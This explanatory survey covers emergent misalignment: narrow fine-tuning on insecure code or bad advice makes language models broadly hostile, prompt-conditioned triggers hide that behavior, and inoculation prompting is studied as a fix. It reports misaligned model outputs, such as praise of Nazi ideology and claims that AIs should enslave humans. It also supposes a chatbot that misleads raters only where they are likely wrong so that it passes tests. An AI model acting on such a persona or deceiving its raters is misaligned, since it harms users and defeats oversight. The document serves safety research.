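According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights $w_0$ can keep the model close enough to them for a linear approximation to describe it, although too strong a penalty may make the model worse at the new task. In this approximation, changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes an output by $g\cdot\Delta$, where the gradient $g$ measures how sensitive that output is to each weight.

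The approximation suggests why exceptions are expensive. Take the output to be the log-odds of a bad answer over a good one, and suppose that training has to raise it by $\delta$ on requests for code, where the gradient is $g_c$. The shortest change to the weights that does this has length $\delta/\lVert g_c\rVert$. Now take an unrelated question whose gradient $g_o$ has the same length, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. As a side effect, the log-odds of a bad answer to that question rise by $\rho\delta$. To avoid this, the weights have to move at right angles to $g_o$, and the shortest change becomes

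$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert g_c\rVert\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, this is 2.3 times as long and the penalty is 5.3 times as large. If the training data are only code, nothing in them rewards the longer route.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues came across an extreme side effect of this kind, which they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 20 percent of the time on questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave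 humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

Two rules fit the 6,000 examples equally well: "harm the user when writing code", which keeps the model's earlier good behavior and adds an exception, and "harm the user", which replaces that behavior. GPT-4o learned something in between, since four out of five answers to the test questions were still acceptable.

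The 20 percent rate is for eight questions that the researchers selected, and another language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues' control experiments are more informative than the exact rate. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the answers imply about whoever is writing them. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, but someone who writes one because a teacher asked for it needn't be.

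The training data doesn't have to be code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the corresponding right answers didn't. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

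Wang and colleagues got similar results from reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. Example answers contain a lot of information about how a bad assistant talks, so a model could pick up a bad character by imitating them, but a reward is a single number and carries much less information. They infer from this that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

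### A bad character from the pretraining data

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for latents that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They selected ten of the 2.1 million latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the bad behavior.

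Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates such features. They kept finding stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. So the concept of a malicious speaker seems to come from ordinary human writing, and fine-tuning only has to make the model act on it. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so it doesn't depend on the safety training companies do after pretraining.

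Wang's and Vetter's teams chose their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted the directions before any bad fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion weights processed the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four fields and found the differences in largely the same few directions, which overlapped by about 51 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random directions.

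| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

This looks like strong evidence that the broad misalignment depends on directions the model already had. But with these directions removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Perhaps giving reckless advice in one field already requires the general character. Or perhaps the intervention raises every alignment score, since Nadaf measured the bad advice and the broad misalignment on the same scale. The study covers only one model, which had already been through instruction training, so it can't show whether the directions formed during pretraining.

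The general character can't be the whole explanation, because misalignment varies a lot from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20 to 50 percent of this variation from how the model represented each question before the bad fine-tuning (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

### Is the narrow version harder to learn?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, they found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. In the explanation of grokking, efficiency concerned the size of the weights. For fine-tuning, the natural counterpart is a lower loss for a given change to the pretrained weights. A stable solution still works after small disturbances, which is roughly what a low local learning coefficient indicates.

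Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in a different way. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some run would fit the advice equally well but stay better aligned elsewhere. No run did, and the small differences they saw shrank as they tested more answers. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The search was limited because nothing in any run discouraged broad changes, so every run may have tended towards the same solution.

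They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on unrelated questions and on the training questions. On one of their two measures, the shifts were more alike for questions that the model had already represented similarly before fine-tuning. The linear approximation predicts this, since a larger $\rho$ means a larger side effect.

If training favours the general solution because exceptions add complexity, bad advice in several fields should strengthen that preference. A narrow solution would need an exception for each field, while the general solution, "give bad advice", covers them all. Nadaf tested this by training a model on a fixed amount of bad text spread over four fields. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 percent after training on a single field, but the difference wasn't statistically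 reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prepared answers, suggested a small extra effect when it counted only the bad answers and the opposite when it compared them with good ones, so the prediction remains unsettled.

### How much bad data does it take?

The experiments so far used only bad examples for fine-tuning, but real training data would contain mostly good ones. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang's team that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure code, which sounds reassuring.

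Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a problem with this. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. Then they asked the usual questions in two ways, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code examples:

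| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, plain question | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, the model showed almost no misalignment on the plain questions. When the questions used the Python format, misalignment was already common at 20 percent insecure code and still detectable at 5 percent. In the linear approximation, the good conversations favor the longer route, because a model that behaves badly everywhere now gets them wrong. The model instead learns to behave well except when the prompt looks like code. This exception is still much wider than the fault in the training data, since the Python-format questions aren't about programming.

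A second experiment made the good and bad examples nearly alike. The models were trained on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if they contained fish. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. On a standard truthfulness test with no mention of fish or the sea, it did as well as before.

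These results don't quite agree with the 75 percent threshold, since Dubiński and colleagues saw almost no misalignment on plain questions at 90 percent. One difference is that Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to similar kinds of request, whereas Dubiński and colleagues mixed conversations with code, which are easy to tell apart. A model can't confine exceptions to a context if nothing marks them. Mixing also doesn't always remove misalignment on plain questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad medical, financial or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases, and that the kind of advice mattered far more.

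The chatbot's low share of bad ratings, 3 percent, is therefore little reassurance by itself. If the chatbot can recognize when a rater is likely to be mistaken, it could learn to mislead people only in those cases and pass every test that doesn't include them.

### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication attempt, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. Any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions.

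The effect replicated in GPT-4o. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible (correlation 0.67), as were models that started out better aligned. But Betley and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, after training on bad advice instead of code.

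The result of the most telling control experiment did not replicate in Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the same code requested for education. The first training step did produce a small difference in the expected direction, but a first step on harmless conversation moved the model towards misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did.

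Other studies also raise doubts about whether models become misaligned because their training data is bad. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on humanlike misalignment needs stronger evidence, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9 percent of the time, and one trained on scatological preferences did so 4.5 percent of the time. An earlier study had reported 4.0 percent for misaligned code. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular caused more. Rates of a few percent may therefore arise because fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier training. That can't easily explain the 20 percent rate in GPT-4o, where training on secure code had no such effect.

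*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. The usual tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein also disagree with Betley and colleagues about whether stopping training early is a good remedy. They saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93 percent of the coding task before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task. In Betley and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model, the versions trained on secure and insecure code also began to behave differently only after about 40 steps,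 but the model kept improving at the coding task after that, so they doubt that stopping early is a good remedy. Part of the disagreement is about how much of the task a developer can give up. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a copy as safe if it wasn't significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, so a slightly misaligned copy could count as safe.

In both accounts, the narrow skill appears before the broad misbehavior, so "easier to learn" can't just mean "learned first". The tendency towards bad answers may grow from the start and only show once it outweighs the model's firm preference for good ones. But Betley and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of misaligned answers, and these too separated only after about 40 steps.

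### Inoculation prompting

If training favors the general solution because the exception is complex, a developer can try to make the exception simpler. Inoculation prompting does this by adding a sentence to the training prompts that accounts for the bad examples, then leaving it out when people use the model. For insecure code, the sentence might be "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A pretrained model already tends to behave badly when told to, so fitting the examples requires less change to how it behaves without that instruction.

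The gradient for predicting ratings, $p-q$, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, where $p$ is here the probability that the model gives a bad answer and $q$ is the share of bad answers in the training data. If all the training answers are bad and $p$ is 1 percent, the pull towards bad answers is 0.99. If the added sentence raises $p$ to 60 percent, the pull falls to 0.4, and part of that affects only how the model responds to the sentence.

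Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained in this way very rarely showed the unwanted trait by default. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that the rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20 percent to roughly 3 percent. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method can keep one trait and drop another. Their training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as after ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. In some cases, the instruction brought out a trait more strongly than the training data did, and the model showed less of it afterwards. The formula predicts this too, because the pull reverses when $p$ is greater than $q$.

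This happens only if the sentence works as an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly suppress it better after training. Many of the prompts that paper tested failed to bring out the trait, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to act as "a villainous and wicked advisor".

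Nadaf found that an inoculation prompt weakened the first training step's push towards broad misalignment. The same prompt with its words scrambled had only about a tenth of the effect, so the prompt's meaning matters. Nadaf didn't check whether the difference lasted to the end of training.

An inoculated model has still learned the bad behavior. Tan and colleagues could bring it back with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code". Even "You write secure code" had some effect. Using three datasets, Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This happened less when the model had generated its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, but neither prevented it completely. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples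 from the original control experiment also became misaligned when a test question mentioned an educational purpose.

So inoculation mainly changes which of the possible outcomes training reaches. The model keeps its good behavior and learns the bad examples as an exception for a certain kind of prompt, though the exception can extend to similar prompts. For the chatbot, the developer could add "say what the rater believes" to every training prompt. The main advantage is that the developer wouldn't need to know which 300 ratings are wrong. The instruction might preserve the model's existing honesty, but it would also account for the 9,700 correct ratings, so the model would learn less from those too. A user who wrote something similar to the instruction might also get flattery.

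### Does the old concept survive inside the model?

The "Alice" and "Bob" experiment directly tests whether a model still represents the truth after training has taught it to say something else. Mallen and colleagues found that the correct answer was easiest to read from the middle layers, and that probes trained on easier questions also worked on harder ones.

Fine-tuning on nothing but insecure code is a harsher test, because no example rewards good behavior the way Alice's prompts rewarded the truth. Here researchers changed the model's activations instead of reading them with a probe. Wang and colleagues could suppress the bad behavior by subtracting one direction, and Vetter and colleagues used the same method to bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misbehavior. That would hardly be possible if fine-tuning had erased what the model knew about behaving well.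 Nadaf's result was weaker. Removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model prevented only 36 percent of its misaligned answers, although removing them during training had prevented all such answers. Either the finished model can produce the same behavior in other ways, or removing the directions after training is less effective.

None of these experiments tested whether the models still distinguished secure from insecure code internally, which would be the closest parallel to Mallen and colleagues' probes.

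The bad concept is also hard to remove. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, then added those directions back to its activations in increasing amounts. The edited model became misaligned at the same amount as the unedited one.

Conditional behavior can also persist after training stops rewarding it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on their test questions. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. The models could then pass the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. The good examples were ordinary conversations, so there were probably few chances during training to correct how the models responded to such prompts.
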